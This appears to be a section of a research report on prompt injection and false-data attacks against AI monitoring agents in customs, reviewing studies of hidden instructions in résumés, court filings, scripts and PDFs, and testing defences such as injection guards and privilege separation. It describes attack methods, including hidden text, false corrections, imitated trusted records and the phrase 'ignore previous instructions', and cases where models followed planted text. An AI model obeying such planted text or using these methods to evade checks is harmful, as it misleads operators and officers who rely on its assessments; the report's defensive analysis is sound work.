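An earlier test on academic papers found a similar pattern. In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5-mini review 1,441 conference papers, then planted instructions in the papers and had it review them again. Narrow requests about the score or the number of weaknesses changed the reviews much more than an order to ignore previous instructions and praise the paper, which had only a small effect. A smuggler would likewise have more reason to ask the agent to change one field than to ask it to clear the whole document.

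### How reliable are the Purdue figures?

The overall rate of 65.1% depends heavily on which models the researchers chose. Three of the five were small open models, which together followed planted text in about 86% of trials. Those three and GPT-4o all date from 2024 or earlier. An operator should expect a rate closer to Claude's from a strong recent model, and a rate above 65.1% from a small free one.

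It isn't clear which Claude model the 10.7% is for. The paper lists Claude 4.6 Sonnet among its models but refers to Claude Sonnet 5 in its results.

The number of trials doesn't match the description either. Two positions, five aims, three versions of each text, five models, six tasks and five documents per task make 4,500 trials:

2 × 5 × 3 × 5 × 6 × 5 = 4,500

The paper reports 3,000 trials, which would fit two versions of each text instead of three. The published percentages are consistent with 3,000, so the mistake may be only in the description, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

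The documents were also artificial. Each model wrote one document per task from a template, and the researchers corrected them by hand. All 500 customs trials therefore used five manifests, and an oddity in one could affect a fifth of the results. The models received plain text files, so the study didn't test whether text hidden in a PDF would survive extraction.

The scoring is a more serious problem. The researchers gave each planted text a marker, such as a particular phrase or number, and a program searched the output for it. This method can count a warning as a success for the attacker. In one trial, Claude reported that a supplier's offer contained an instruction to change the price to one cent, and used the real total of $11,040. An operator would want that response, but a search for the false price would find it in the warning. The paper doesn't show how often this happened, so Claude's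 45% for falsification may be too high.

A warning can itself be a failure if it repeats private information. In another trial, Claude warned that a confidential reference number seemed out of place but included the number in the warning. Watson and colleagues treat this as a leak. They are right if the record goes to an outsider, but the warning is useful if only the operator's own staff read it.

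The program could also make the opposite error, because a search for the exact marker would miss cases where a model followed the planted text but worded the result differently.

The researchers also ran 150 trials without any planted text, but they didn't check whether those outputs were correct. Small models sometimes leave out a field or break the required format without any attack. If a model drops a substance from 20% of clean manifests, it will probably make the same mistake in at least some trials with planted text, and those mistakes will look like successful attacks. The small models' rates for suppression and broken formats are therefore probably too high.

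None of this is likely to explain the whole gap between 10.7% and 89.7%. The choice of model almost certainly matters, but a customs operator can't use the study to reliably estimate how often attacks would succeed against its own agent. A successful attack in this test only changed a record. Whether a false record would also get a shipment cleared depends on what the operator checks afterwards.

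### Hidden text in real résumés

The best evidence that people do this comes from hiring. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched 196,682 résumés from hireEZ, a recruitment software company that took part in the study. Their detector looked for text that a person would have trouble seeing, then used GPT-5 to classify each hidden passage as attempted manipulation or a formatting accident. It flagged 2,030 résumés, or about 1%.

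Zhang, Jiang and colleagues call this share a lower bound, but the true share could be lower or much higher. Their manual checks suggest that about 86% of the flags were correct, which would reduce the share to about 0.9%. They also read 100 résumés that two detectors had cleared and found no hidden text. As with clean customs inspections, a sample of 100 can't rule out a rate of up to about 3% among the cleared résumés, so the total could be as high as about 4%.

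In over 90% of the flagged résumés, applicants had hidden lists of skills, invented experience or phrases copied from the job advertisement, but no instructions. By the study's percentages, only about 140 résumés, or roughly one in 1,400, contained an explicit order to the software. Hidden keywords were already common in 2019, before employers made much use of language models, because older software also searched for keywords.

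*ResumeShield* (2026) gives a reason for an attacker to put invented qualifications in a résumé rather than orders. Many hiring systems first sort a résumé into fields such as skills and education, and this step may drop an order but keep a false skill. Monitoring agents also sort documents into fields, so a trader may find a false weight or origin more reliable than an order, and it can mislead the agent even if it isn't hidden.

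The trend is less clear than the publicity suggests. *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* (Kingery, 2026), a Duke University article, reports that the number of résumés with hidden text rose sevenfold between July 2024 and November 2025. But in the study, the share of résumés with hidden text fell from about 1.5% to 1.0% over those months. The number rose because hireEZ received many more résumés.

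The 1% figure shouldn't be applied to customs, because traders face different risks and rewards from job applicants. An applicant caught cheating usually loses the chance at one job, whereas a trader can lose the goods and face a fine or prosecution. But one cleared shipment can also be worth far more than a job interview. Applicants also compete with each other, and according to *ResumeShield*, hidden self-praise helps when few of them use it and stops helping when many do. If a customs agent judges each shipment separately, hidden text could keep fooling it however many traders use it.

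The study didn't test whether the hidden text got anyone an interview. One of its authors told Kingery that some applicants may have used a template without knowing it contained hidden text. The same could happen to an exporter who downloads an invoice template, so hidden text in a trade document doesn't prove that the trader put it there.

### Hidden instructions in court filings

Mondaq's *The Court Prompt Injection Was The Harmless One* describes a May 2026 ruling by a labour court in Parauapebas, Brazil, against two lawyers who had hidden instructions to the court's AI in a filing. The hidden text told the AI to examine the filing only lightly and not to challenge the attached documents. The court's software, Galileu, flagged the passage before its model processed it. The judge fined the lawyers 10% of the amount in dispute, about R$84,000 ($16,000), and referred them to the bar.

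More Brazilian cases soon followed. OECD's *Lawyers Use Prompt Injection to Manipulate Judicial AI Systems in Brazil* (2026) records attempts at the state court of Minas Gerais. Rondônia Dinâmica (2026) reports that the bar in Rondônia suspended a lawyer during an investigation into hidden commands. A technical note from CIJMG (2026), a Brazilian judicial body, treats hidden prompts as inherently deliberate, unlike the careless use of citations invented by an AI. That makes sense for a lawyer who wrote the hidden text, but it would be unfair to someone who unknowingly used a template containing it.

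In July 2026, a man representing himself in a Connecticut lawsuit put an instruction in tiny white type at the top and bottom of a motion, asking any AI model reviewing the document to agree with him. The judge, Walter Spader, noticed it on a printout and ordered him to explain, but the man hid more messages in his next filings. In August, Spader ordered him to file on paper and in person from then on. 404 Media also found the hidden text in the filings, which it downloaded from the court's website.

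The court doesn't use AI to process filings, so the instruction couldn't have worked, but Spader punished the attempt anyway. The Brazilian filing in Parauapebas failed because of a check that ran before the model. Both cases show that people will risk a penalty to influence an AI reviewer, sometimes without knowing whether one exists. Neither shows whether a model would have followed the text.

### Notices to the AI in Cloudflare's scripts

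Cloudflare, a company that runs websites and programs on its network for customers, uses language models to look for abusive programs. Like customs, it has to judge material written by people who may want to deceive it. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the company's staff found a script with thousands of lines of notices addressed to AI. The notices, in several languages, falsely described the script as safe.

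The company then tested seven models, which it doesn't name, on 100 scripts that it knew to be malicious or abusive. It made 18,400 calls, varying the number of notices added. With up to 20 notices, the detection rate of the most vulnerable model, one of the cheaper ones, fell from 90% to 67%. Very large numbers of notices often had the opposite effect, because most models treated the repetition as a sign of fraud. With 1,000 notices, one model detected 91% of the scripts.

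Cloudflare also reports that detection averaged 53% when notices made up a tiny share of the file, compared with 67% without any notices and 99% when they made up a large share. These figures probably exaggerate the effect of the notices, because the same few notices make up a smaller share of a larger file, and the models did far worse on large files anyway. They caught nearly all the malicious scripts below 500 kilobytes, but only 12% to 18% of those above three megabytes, with or without notices. The result for the most vulnerable model is more convincing because it compares the same scripts with and without notices.

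The effect of size may be the more important finding for customs. A trader could hide one revealing line in hundreds of pages of real product specifications without giving the agent any orders. Computer code differs from trade documents, so the percentages don't carry over, but long files are common in both.

When there were very many notices, some of the strongest models gave garbled answers or no verdict. A customs system that clears any file not explicitly flagged would then let the shipment through, even though the model had not found it compliant.

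All 100 scripts were malicious, so the test couldn't measure how often the notices led a model to flag harmless code. This matters because some models became more suspicious when the notices were in Russian, Chinese or Arabic. If a monitoring agent reacted the same way to ordinary trade documents, it would raise more false alarms about lawful traders who write in those languages.

### Do current models ignore crude attempts?

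Sceptics have good evidence that the crudest attacks no longer work well on the best models. Claude followed none of the open override instructions in the Purdue test. Cloudflare concluded that for most of the strongest models it tested, notices addressed to the AI were more likely to expose an attack than to help it. Masnick and Moody report that when lawyers tried hidden text on several models, some quickly pointed it out, but others didn't.

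IT Brew's *Threat actors tailor prompt-injection tricks* describes a similar tactic in phishing emails, which contained long, harmless hidden passages, including a whole romance novel, apparently to make AI filters treat the emails as safe. The engineer who found the emails said of the tactic, "We did not see it work."

Still, even a simple hidden instruction can work on a model if nothing about it looks suspicious. Infostart's *Rejtett parancsokkal is vezérelhető a mesterséges intelligencia, és súlyosak a következmények* (2026) reports on a history professor who hid a request in white letters in an online exam, asking any AI to mention Madagascar in an essay on the Industrial Revolution. Of his 35 students, 32 submitted answers that mentioned it. This wasn't a controlled experiment, and nobody knows which models the students used. The request was also harmless, so a model had less reason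 to refuse it than an order to clear a shipment. But a request to correct a weight or a product name can look just as harmless.

The sceptics' evidence is therefore strongest for open attempts to override the agent's instructions and weakest for small false corrections. It also applies mainly to the best models, and an operator that checks millions of documents has a reason to choose a cheaper model.

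A low success rate may not protect an operator against someone who can keep trying. Suppose that planted text works 2% of the time, which is roughly Claude's rate without falsification, and that each attempt is independent. A trader who plants it in 50 shipments has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once:

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64

If the agent ignores hidden text without reporting it, the trader can try again without consequence. Reporting the first attempt could prevent further attempts. Claude's warnings in the Purdue test are therefore more useful than silently ignoring the text, provided that someone reads them.

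### Has anyone done this to a customs agent?

No public report seems to confirm that anyone has used a prompt injection in a real customs or trade document to deceive a monitoring agent. The nearest case comes from a security test. *How a 30-Word PDF Approved Unsafe Products for Shipment* (Mound, 2026) describes how a test document with no laboratory results led a retailer's AI to report that a product had passed its safety test. Mound's company sells security tests, the retailer is anonymous, and nobody independent has confirmed the account, so the case illustrates a possible attack but isn't evidence that smugglers use it.

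The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that there have been none. A successful injection goes unnoticed like any other miss, because nobody has a reason to look at the file again. An officer who does look may not see the hidden text. A broker or carrier that discovers an attack has little to gain from telling its customers. Customs files are also mostly confidential, unlike the Connecticut filings, which anyone could download, and the Brazilian ruling, which was public.

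Hidden instructions may also actually be rare in customs. Few authorities are known to use agents that could follow them, and a hidden instruction leaves written evidence in a document the trader supplied. A smuggler who puts a false price on the invoice instead avoids that risk and can later call the price a mistake.

A customs authority could check for hidden instructions by searching the PDFs it already holds. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues estimate that running their detector on all of the nearly 200,000 résumés takes about 75 hours and costs $20. A customs search would also be cheap, though the detector would need adjusting for invoices and certificates and would miss instructions in plain view. No customs authority seems to have published such a search.

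## How well do defences against hidden instructions work?

Defences against planted instructions stop many crude attacks, but researchers who adapted their attacks have broken most of the defences they tried. Filters that look for suspicious text also raise false alarms, and some flagged more than 90% of ordinary contracts. Designs that limit what planted text can influence look more promising, although they can't stop it from changing a weight or a price. Nobody seems to have published a test of any of these defences on real customs files.

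### Accepting structured data instead of PDFs

An operator can remove many places to hide instructions by asking traders to send data in fixed fields instead of free-form files. A quantity field can accept only numbers, and an origin field can accept only country codes from a list, so neither can hold a sentence. Data sent this way also has no rendered page that could differ from the stored text, so an officer and an agent can read the same record.

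Some fields, including the goods description and the parties' names and addresses, still need free text. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, planted instructions in the product names of a simulated shop's database, because sellers on a marketplace write those names. Liu tested fifteen injection guards, which are small classifiers that inspect text before the main model reads it. With each guard set to wrongly flag 1% of clean records, the worst caught 3% of the planted instructions and the best caught all of them.

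A goods description is the nearest equivalent on a customs declaration. Software could limit its length, but a short false description would still fit, and a number field would still accept a false weight. Certificates and packing lists may also keep arriving as PDFs or scans, especially from small exporters.

### Comparing the page with the extracted text

When an operator has to accept PDFs, software can check whether the text that the model will receive matches what a person would see. Murray (2025), in *PhantomLint*, built a tool that does this in four steps:

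1. It extracts the stored text and looks for passages that resemble any of ten typical instructions to an AI.
2. It draws the part of the page where each suspicious passage should appear.
3. It reads that image with optical character recognition (OCR), which turns pictures of letters into text.
4. It reports any suspicious words that are in the stored text but not in the image.

The tool works however someone hid the text, because it only checks whether the words are visible. Murray ran it on 3,402 documents, including 3,257 papers accepted by a machine-learning conference. It raised three false alarms on those papers (about 0.09%), two caused by OCR errors near non-English letters and one by very small print. Another 119 real documents contained instructions to an AI. The tool flagged all 113 in which the instructions were hidden and none of the six in which they were in plain view.

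The perfect score probably overstates how well the tool works, because Murray found many of those documents by searching the web for phrases like the ones the tool looks for. A hidden line giving a false weight doesn't resemble any of those phrases, so the tool would miss it. An operator could skip the first step and compare all the text, but then every OCR error would look like hidden text. Small print, part numbers and foreign names would probably cause many such errors in trade documents.

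The text stored in a PDF can also differ from the visible page without any hidden words. In *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, Liu and Ming (2026) found 25 ways to make the two differ and tested them on 16 PDF tools and seven commercial AI services. Every service was vulnerable to at least 12 of them. Sometimes the visible words came out in a different order, which could swap the net and gross weights in a packing list. PhantomLint checks only whether each word is present, so a reordered table could pass.

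A simpler option is to give the model only the image of the page, so that it works from what an officer sees. Instructions in plain view would still get through, and the operator would have to confirm that the product uses only the image. Liu and Ming found a web service that seemed to read short PDFs as images but use the stored text for longer ones. OCR can also read text that people would miss. Murray's OCR program could read almost-white letters on a white page, so he had the tool blur faint areas first.

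### Looking for signs of hiding in the file

A PDF can contain signs that text was hidden, such as a position off the page or a marking that makes the text invisible, but these signs are lost when software extracts the text. *CrackedPDFs* (Thienpreecha and Subramanian, 2026) tests detectors that use these signs on 29,322 one-page PDFs generated for the study, some of them invoices and receipts.

Their best detector combined the traces with the extracted text. They tested it on 2,919 files that it hadn't trained on. It found 971 of the 973 files with hidden instructions and wrongly flagged 78 of the 1,946 without them. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.960 out of 1. Meta's Prompt Guard, which received only the extracted text, caught about 25% of the files with hidden instructions.

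The 78 false alarms amount to 4% of the clean files. Half of the clean files were untouched originals, and the other half were harmless variants made to match the files with hidden instructions. The published accuracy figures imply that the detector flagged about 8% of the variants and almost none of the originals. The false alarm rate on real trade documents therefore depends on which group they resemble. Scanning software often adds an invisible layer of text to make pages searchable, and a detector could easily mistake this layer for an attack.

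Thienpreecha and Subramanian don't claim their results hold for real-world PDFs, scanned documents or attackers who adapt. One program produced all the hidden text, and a simple text-only model got a perfect score partly by recognising artificial phrases the program had left behind. The researchers removed the known markers before testing their main detector, but the detector still did badly on at least one hiding method left out of its training.

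### Injection guards on contracts

Contracts are probably the closest thing to trade documents on which anyone has tested guards thoroughly. In both cases, the other party writes the document and may benefit from a careless review. Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026), in *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, ran eleven freely available guards on 683 private commercial contracts and 510 public ones. They split each contract into pieces, usually of a few hundred words, and counted the contract as flagged if a guard flagged any piece.

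To measure detection, the researchers inserted nine instructions, one at a time, into 60 contracts from each collection. Some of these instructions openly told the AI to ignore its instructions, while others looked like ordinary clauses. The researchers also wrote five simple text patterns to search for well-known phrases, such as an order to disregard previous instructions.

The table shows some of the results. The false-alarm columns use each guard's normal setting. The last column shows the share of attacks each guard caught in the private contracts when the researchers adjusted it to flag 1% of clean ones.

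| Guard | Clean private contracts flagged | Clean public contracts flagged | Attacks caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 92.39% | 100% | close to 0% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 60.61% | 42.55% | 0% |
| Horizon Labs | 15.37% | 11.76% | 38.0% |
| PIGuard | 8.64% | 11.96% | 4.6% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger version | 1.02% | 0.20% | 21.3% |
| Prompt Guard 2, smaller version | 0% | 0% | 0.4% |
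| Five text patterns | 0.29% | 0% | 22.2% (not adjustable) |

No guard both caught more attacks and raised fewer false alarms than the five fixed-phrase patterns. Horizon Labs caught more attacks but also flagged many more clean contracts. The smaller Prompt Guard 2 raised no false alarms because it flagged almost nothing. The patterns are a poor defence, since they caught only two of the nine instructions and anyone can avoid them by using different wording.

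Heimann, Taylor and Jacob work for Ivo AI, a contract-review company, and the private contracts came from a working review system. Other researchers can't check the private contracts, but the guards did similarly badly on the public ones, so the company's interests probably don't explain the result.

### Why do formal documents confuse guards?

Contracts, like honest trade documents, contain legitimate orders, such as that a supplier shall deliver by Friday or that a buyer must report defects within ten days. Most of the guards were built for chat, where a sudden order inside a text is more suspicious, and many respond more to how an instruction is worded than to what following it would do.

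Heimann and colleagues tested this with 504 sentences that differed in one feature at a time. Replacing "must" with "shall" barely changed most guards' scores, so "shall" alone doesn't seem to cause the false alarms, though every test sentence contained one word or the other. Adding an order to ignore previous instructions raised scores sharply unless they were already near the maximum. ProtectAI v2's scores rose almost as much when the added text was "Notwithstanding any other provision hereof", a standard legal opening.

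The guards were poor at telling harmful instructions from harmless ones written in the same style. Wolf Defender did this best, but it flagged harmful instructions only about 28 percentage points more often than harmless ones. Most guards were also less likely to flag an instruction when it addressed an AI system by name instead of as "you", although that should be a warning sign.

For five of the eleven guards, the choice of contract explained more than 70% of the variation in scores, much more than the inserted text did. If the same happens with invoices, a trader whose template triggers the guard will get a false alarm on nearly every shipment.

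### A language model as the guard

An operator can also ask a general language model whether a passage tries to manipulate an automated reader. Heimann and colleagues tested this with two Claude models, the cheaper Haiku 4.5 and the stronger Opus 4.8. Both judged whom an instruction addressed and what it would do. They flagged harmful instructions more often than harmless ones by 94 and 98 percentage points, a far larger difference than any guard achieved.

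Haiku too often flagged harmless requests to an AI. For example, about 80% of the time it flagged a clause that asked AI reviewers to mention the contract's date. The researchers therefore built a cascade, in which Haiku reads everything and Opus checks only what Haiku flags. The cascade caught 90% of the attacks, raised no false alarms on clean contracts and stopped flagging the harmless clause. It cost less than a sixth as much as using Opus for everything.

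As in sanctions screening, the cascade can't recover anything that its first step misses. The zero false-alarm rate is also uncertain, because the researchers seem to have tested the models on far fewer contracts than they used for the guards. Haiku alone wrongly flagged 1.67% of private contracts and 5.00% of public ones, which matches one and three contracts out of 60 but no whole number out of 683 or 510. Finding no false alarms among 60 contracts is consistent with a true rate of nearly 5%.

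The models also caught some statements that contain no instruction, such as a claim that lawyers have already settled the question, but the guards caught almost none of these. A trade equivalent would be a note on an invoice saying that customs has already confirmed the product code. Such a note may be true, so recognising it doesn't show that anyone is cheating.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) points out that a prompted guard is itself a language model, so planted text might influence it too. Using a different model for the guard than for the main agent might help, because the same text would then have to fool both models.

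### What would a 1% false-alarm rate cost?

A guard that wrongly flags 1% of a million clean documents produces 10,000 false alarms. At five minutes each, checking them would take one person about 833 hours, or nearly 21 weeks of full-time work.

Suppose another 100 documents do contain planted instructions and the guard catches 38% of them, the best rate in the table. Only 38 of the 10,038 flagged documents, or about one in 264, would then contain an attack, and the reviewers could easily stop paying attention long before they reached one.

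False flags do more harm if they stop the goods. If each shipment has three documents and errors are independent, a 1% false-flag rate per document would hold up about 3% of lawful shipments. It would be better to respond to a flag by reading the document in a safer way, such as from an image of the page, and to hold the shipment only if a problem remains.

### Would guards do better on trade documents?

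Trade documents are usually shorter than contracts, which should reduce false alarms. The typical contract in the study was split into 13 pieces, and a false alarm on any piece flagged the whole contract. If a guard has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging each piece, independently of the others, it will wrongly flag about 12% of such contracts but 1% of invoices that fit in one piece.

Detectors can wrongly flag clean text more often when it is very short. The share of clean passages that the original Prompt Guard flagged fell by 37 percentage points when the passages grew from 64 to 96 tokens (roughly 50 to 75 words). Many goods descriptions are shorter than that.

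Tables and field labels can also cause a guard to flag harmless text. In Liu's tests, ProtectAI v2 flagged 1.2% of ordinary emails, but 30% and 67% of clean records from two simulated business systems. PIGuard gave the harmless record "Password updated" the highest possible suspicion score. In one test, removing the field labels cut PIGuard's false alarm rate from 20% to 6.7%. Horizon Labs flagged less than 1% of these records but 12% to 15% of contracts, so a guard that does well on one type of document may do badly on another.

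The contract study covered only English-language contracts, so it doesn't show how guards handle a Vietnamese invoice or a bilingual certificate. Most of the contracts had damaged text, such as words broken by stray spaces, but this explained only about 3% of the variation in the guards' scores. That is somewhat reassuring for scanned documents, although a badly scanned table may be harder for guards to handle.

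Liu recommends measuring false alarms on the text that the agent will receive. A broker could do this cheaply by running a guard on last year's invoices and having someone check the ones it flags. To measure missed attacks, the broker would also have to plant instructions in copies of those invoices, in every language and format it handles.

### Separating reading from deciding

An operator can limit what a successful attack can do instead of trying to recognise every attack. One model reads the document but can't take any action, and a second model, or ordinary code, decides what to do without reading the document. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version in which the reading model may pass on only numbers, yes-or-no answers and choices from a fixed list. None of these can contain a planted sentence, so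 the sentence can't reach the model or code that decides what to do.

For the Ohio company's pumps, the reading model might return:

- quantity: 240
- unit price: 310
- currency: US dollars, from a fixed list
- fluoropolymer lining: yes, no or not stated

Code could then check the total and refer lined pumps for export-control review. The seller's name doesn't fit these types, but the reading model could store it where conventional screening software can compare it with the sanctions list. The deciding model would receive only the match score.

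Jacob and colleagues built agents of this kind for shopping, scheduling meetings and fixing software, and planted instructions never succeeded against them. However, the researchers didn't count false information as prompt injection. They argue that an attacker who controls the reading model can do no harm because that model doesn't choose actions, but in customs the values it returns largely decide the action. If planted text makes the model answer "no" when asked whether a lined pump has a lining, the code will work as designed and apply the rule for unlined pumps.

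Separation therefore protects well against an order to clear the shipment, but much less against a false correction, which was the most successful kind of attack in the Purdue experiment. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a similar limit in an assistant that commits to a plan before it reads a calendar. Text planted in the calendar can't add a step to the plan, but it can change the email the assistant writes.

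An operator could reduce this risk by having one model read the stored text and another read the page image, then using code to compare the values they extract. Comparing a dozen values should cause fewer false alarms than comparing every word. This check wouldn't catch a false value that is visible on the page, because both models would read it.

*Twin Agent* (2026) explains that strict separation also makes an agent less flexible, because the agent plans its work before it knows what is in the documents. If a packing list unexpectedly names a second factory, a fixed plan may have no step for looking it up. An operator can add steps for common surprises, but an agent that investigates whatever it finds must let the documents influence its plan.

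### What happens when attackers adapt?

Most of these tests used attacks written in advance, but a real attacker can change the wording after a failure. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks against twelve published defences, including several well-known guards, and most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. They still consider guards useful against unsophisticated attempts. In *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a filter that cleaned incoming text did not fail noticeably until the attacker adapted to it.

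Newer models are still vulnerable to hidden instructions. The most resistant model in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) withstood 87% of attacks when the attacker could query it 150 times, but only 66% when the attacker had the most tries the study allowed.

A trader would usually have a harder time than these attackers, because he may wait days to learn whether a shipment cleared and won't know why. But anyone can download the guards from the contract study, so a trader who knows which one an operator uses can practise against it without sending a shipment.

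Checks in ordinary code have held up better so far. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), adaptive attacks eventually broke every defence that relied on the model to protect itself, while a code check on the model's answers let nothing through in 15,000 attacks. That test was about keeping secrets, though, and software can find a known secret by searching the answer for it. A wrong clearance is harder for software to detect.

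Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which checks an agent's actions against a set of rules. It cut the share of attacks that succeeded from about 26% to 4%, and an attack designed to get around it did no better. However, the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 45% to 27%. The researchers work for a security company. They tested only one small model with one kind of adaptive attack, so a more skilled attacker might still get through.

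They also note that controlling an agent's actions doesn't help when the harm comes from the text it writes. Many monitoring agents mainly write assessments for people to act on. Code can prevent such an agent from releasing a shipment, but an officer who trusts its misleading summary may still release the goods.

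## How can false facts mislead an agent without any instruction?

An agent can read every document correctly, follow its own instructions and still clear an unlawful shipment if the documents are false. Unlike a planted instruction, which is meant to direct the agent's actions, a planted fact changes the information about the goods or the seller that the agent uses to decide. The false corrections in the Purdue experiment fell between the two, since the true value was still in the document. A trader who writes a false value from the start doesn't need a correction, because the true value never appears in the file.

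### A shipment whose papers all agree

Suppose the Ohio company's 240 pumps really come from a factory in China and cost $430 each. The Vietnamese seller is a shell company with no real business. Buyer and seller have agreed to put $310 per pump on the invoice and settle the rest separately. If the duty were 10% on Vietnamese pumps and 35% on Chinese ones (both rates are invented), the importer would pay $7,440 on the declared value of $74,400. It should pay $36,120 on the true value of $103,200, so the fraud saves it $28,680.

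| False statement | Where it appears | Outside record that would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| The pumps come from Vietnam | Invoice, certificate of origin, declaration | China's record of their export to Vietnam |
| They cost $310 each | Invoice, declaration | Bank records of both payments |
| The seller is a manufacturer | Registry entry, website | A visit to the address, or the factory's electricity bills |

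The Chinese export record would be the most useful. It might show 240 pumps of the same model and weight being shipped to the seller's address three weeks earlier. Even that wouldn't quite settle the matter, because the seller could have imported those pumps for local customers and made another 240 itself. Matching serial numbers would settle it. But an American broker can't normally look up Chinese export records, and a customs authority can do so only if the two countries share them.

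Comparing the documents with each other doesn't help against this kind of fraud. Suppose that 1% of files are careful frauds and that 99% of those agree internally, while 90% of honest files do, because honest people make typing errors. The share of frauds among the files that agree is then:

(0.01 × 0.99) / (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.99 × 0.90) ≈ 0.011

That is 1.1%, slightly more than before the check. So an agent that lowers its risk score because the papers match misjudges careful fraudsters.

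Careless fraudsters are easier to catch. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Norfolk CBP officers seize about $170k in automotive struts and shocks* describes a container whose papers listed different values and buyers, had signatures that didn't match, and included a driver's licence that turned out to be a sample. An agent comparing the documents could have caught much of this.

A plywood shipment seized in August 2026 shows the value of evidence from outside the documents. According to CBS News' *CBP seizes $142K in plywood allegedly imported using stolen identity*, the importer had used a stolen identity and altered the invoice. The declaration listed Indonesian plywood worth nearly $19,000, but CBP found that it came from China and was worth $142,000. The identity theft victim confirmed that they had not ordered any plywood, which comparing the documents could not have revealed.

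*Beyond fake invoices* (Bhinder, 2026) argues that the most dangerous trade-finance fraud may be a transaction that looks entirely real. This is a lawyer's opinion in a sponsored column, but it fits the calculation above. Real documents can also contain false facts. PYMNTS's *Fake Shipments, Fast Cash* recommends looking for discrepancies between documents, but warns that fraudsters may bribe officials to issue false certificates of origin. If an agent asked the issuing office about such a certificate, the office might well confirm it.

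### A name that changed a search

The party being checked can also distort what an agent finds outside the file. Unit21 sells software that investigates possible financial crime for banks and other companies. Its agents search for adverse media, meaning news reports that link a person or company to wrongdoing. *Risk Decisions in the Era of AI* (Perelman, 2026) describes a test of the software by Doyensec, a security firm that Unit21 hired.

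The software built its searches directly from the fields of the record under review. Search engines treat some characters as commands, and one such character in the name field made the search leave out the most relevant results. When Doyensec tried this with a well-known subject, the agent reported no adverse news and described an unrelated person instead.

This attack gave the language model no instructions. The model summarised the search results it was given, but the text in the name field had changed the search query. Unit21 says it has fixed the fault by removing characters with a special meaning before the search runs. Doyensec also tested extensively for prompt injection and found no exploitable end-to-end path.

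Perelman credits the design for that second result, because ordinary code assembles the data and the model can't write its own database queries. She is Unit21's product marketing lead, and the company published her account. Companies rarely gain by inventing faults in their own products, so the account is better evidence that the fault existed than that the rest of the product is safe.

The finding applies fairly well to trade documents, because a seller decides how to write its name on an invoice and a monitoring agent may search for that name. A lawful name that contains such a character could also accidentally spoil a search. Nobody seems to have measured how many products have this fault. An operator can test its own agent by giving it the names of companies with well-known convictions and checking that it finds the convictions. Software can also compare the names in the results with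 the name under review, which would have exposed the mix-up in Doyensec's test.

### When an agent mistakes the seller's text for a trusted record

Agents have reason to trust some data more than others. For example, the email service supplies the sender's address in an email, but the sender can write anything in the message. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied attacks that hide this difference from the model. The attacker's text imitates the layout of the data around it, so the model mistakes part of a message for a separate record from the email service. The agent then continues its proper task, using false data that seem to come from a reliable source.

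A seller might similarly use the free-text description of its business to imitate a second registry entry with an earlier founding date. Imitating the result of a check could do more harm. In one attack on real programming agents, planted text led them to treat a piece of code as already retrieved and read, so they accepted the real code without looking at it. A monitoring agent might likewise treat its search of the sanctions list as already done.

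Choi and colleagues first tested six models from the second half of 2025 on questions about structured data, such as emails and calendar entries. Attacks that planted false data succeeded 31.3% to 43.3% of the time. The researchers then tested one of the models, GPT-5.2, as an agent on simulated office, banking and travel tasks. Of 108 data attacks, 49.1% succeeded, compared with 0.2% of 935 attacks that planted instructions. The training that taught the model to ignore planted instructions therefore did little to protect it from false data.

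Three of the added defences left more than 40% of the data attacks successful. The table shows three that helped more.

| Defence added to GPT-5.2 | Data attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Unpredictable tags on field names | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Rules that restrict the agent's actions | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| Strict tracking of where data came from | 0% | 36.5% |

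Meta's Prompt Guard 2 detected none of the 108 attacks, because they contained no suspicious instructions. Separating the model that reads from the model that decides still let 25% of attacks through, because the reading model passed on false values.

In strict tracking, software labels data by source and blocks actions that depend on data from an untrusted source. This stopped every attack, but the agent completed fewer than half as many tasks. The drop might be smaller for a monitoring agent with a short, fixed list of checks, though nobody seems to have tested this.

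The percentages come from email, web and office work, so they shouldn't be used as estimates for customs. The attackers also knew how the agent arranged its data. A trader could probably learn this more easily about a commercially available product than about a customs authority's internal system. The general weakness still applies to customs, because a monitoring agent also reads trusted records alongside text the seller wrote.

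### How far do company registries verify what companies file?

A registry entry can look like independent evidence even when the company wrote it. Companies House's *Using the Find and update company information service* (2021) warned users of the UK's company register that the registry checked only whether documents were complete and signed, and that it had no legal power or capability to verify their accuracy.

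Companies House can now query, reject and remove filings, according to its *Then and now* (2025). Since 18 November 2025, it has also required identity checks on directors and on people who control companies, with a year's transition for those already in these roles. ABC Money's *About 90% of live companies complete Companies House identity checks* (2026) reports that, by 11 November 2026, 88.1% of companies had met the requirements tied to their annual filing. People had completed the checks for 85.55% of the company positions where they were due.

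These checks make it harder to invent a director, but they don't show that a company has a factory or does any business. Companies House's *Third progress report on the implementation and operation* (2026) describes five companies that filed false accounts, some of them forged, showing turnovers of up to £642 million. The companies had no genuine business activity and named reputable accountants and solicitors as their auditors without telling them. An agent that looked up these companies could have reported that they were large and audited.

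The same report describes three connected firms that helped register more than 11,000 companies, mainly for clients in China. Thousands of these companies had no real presence in the UK. The High Court shut down the three firms and the five companies with false accounts. These cases show how inaccurate a registry entry can be, but not what share of entries are false. Registries in other countries may check more or less than the British one.

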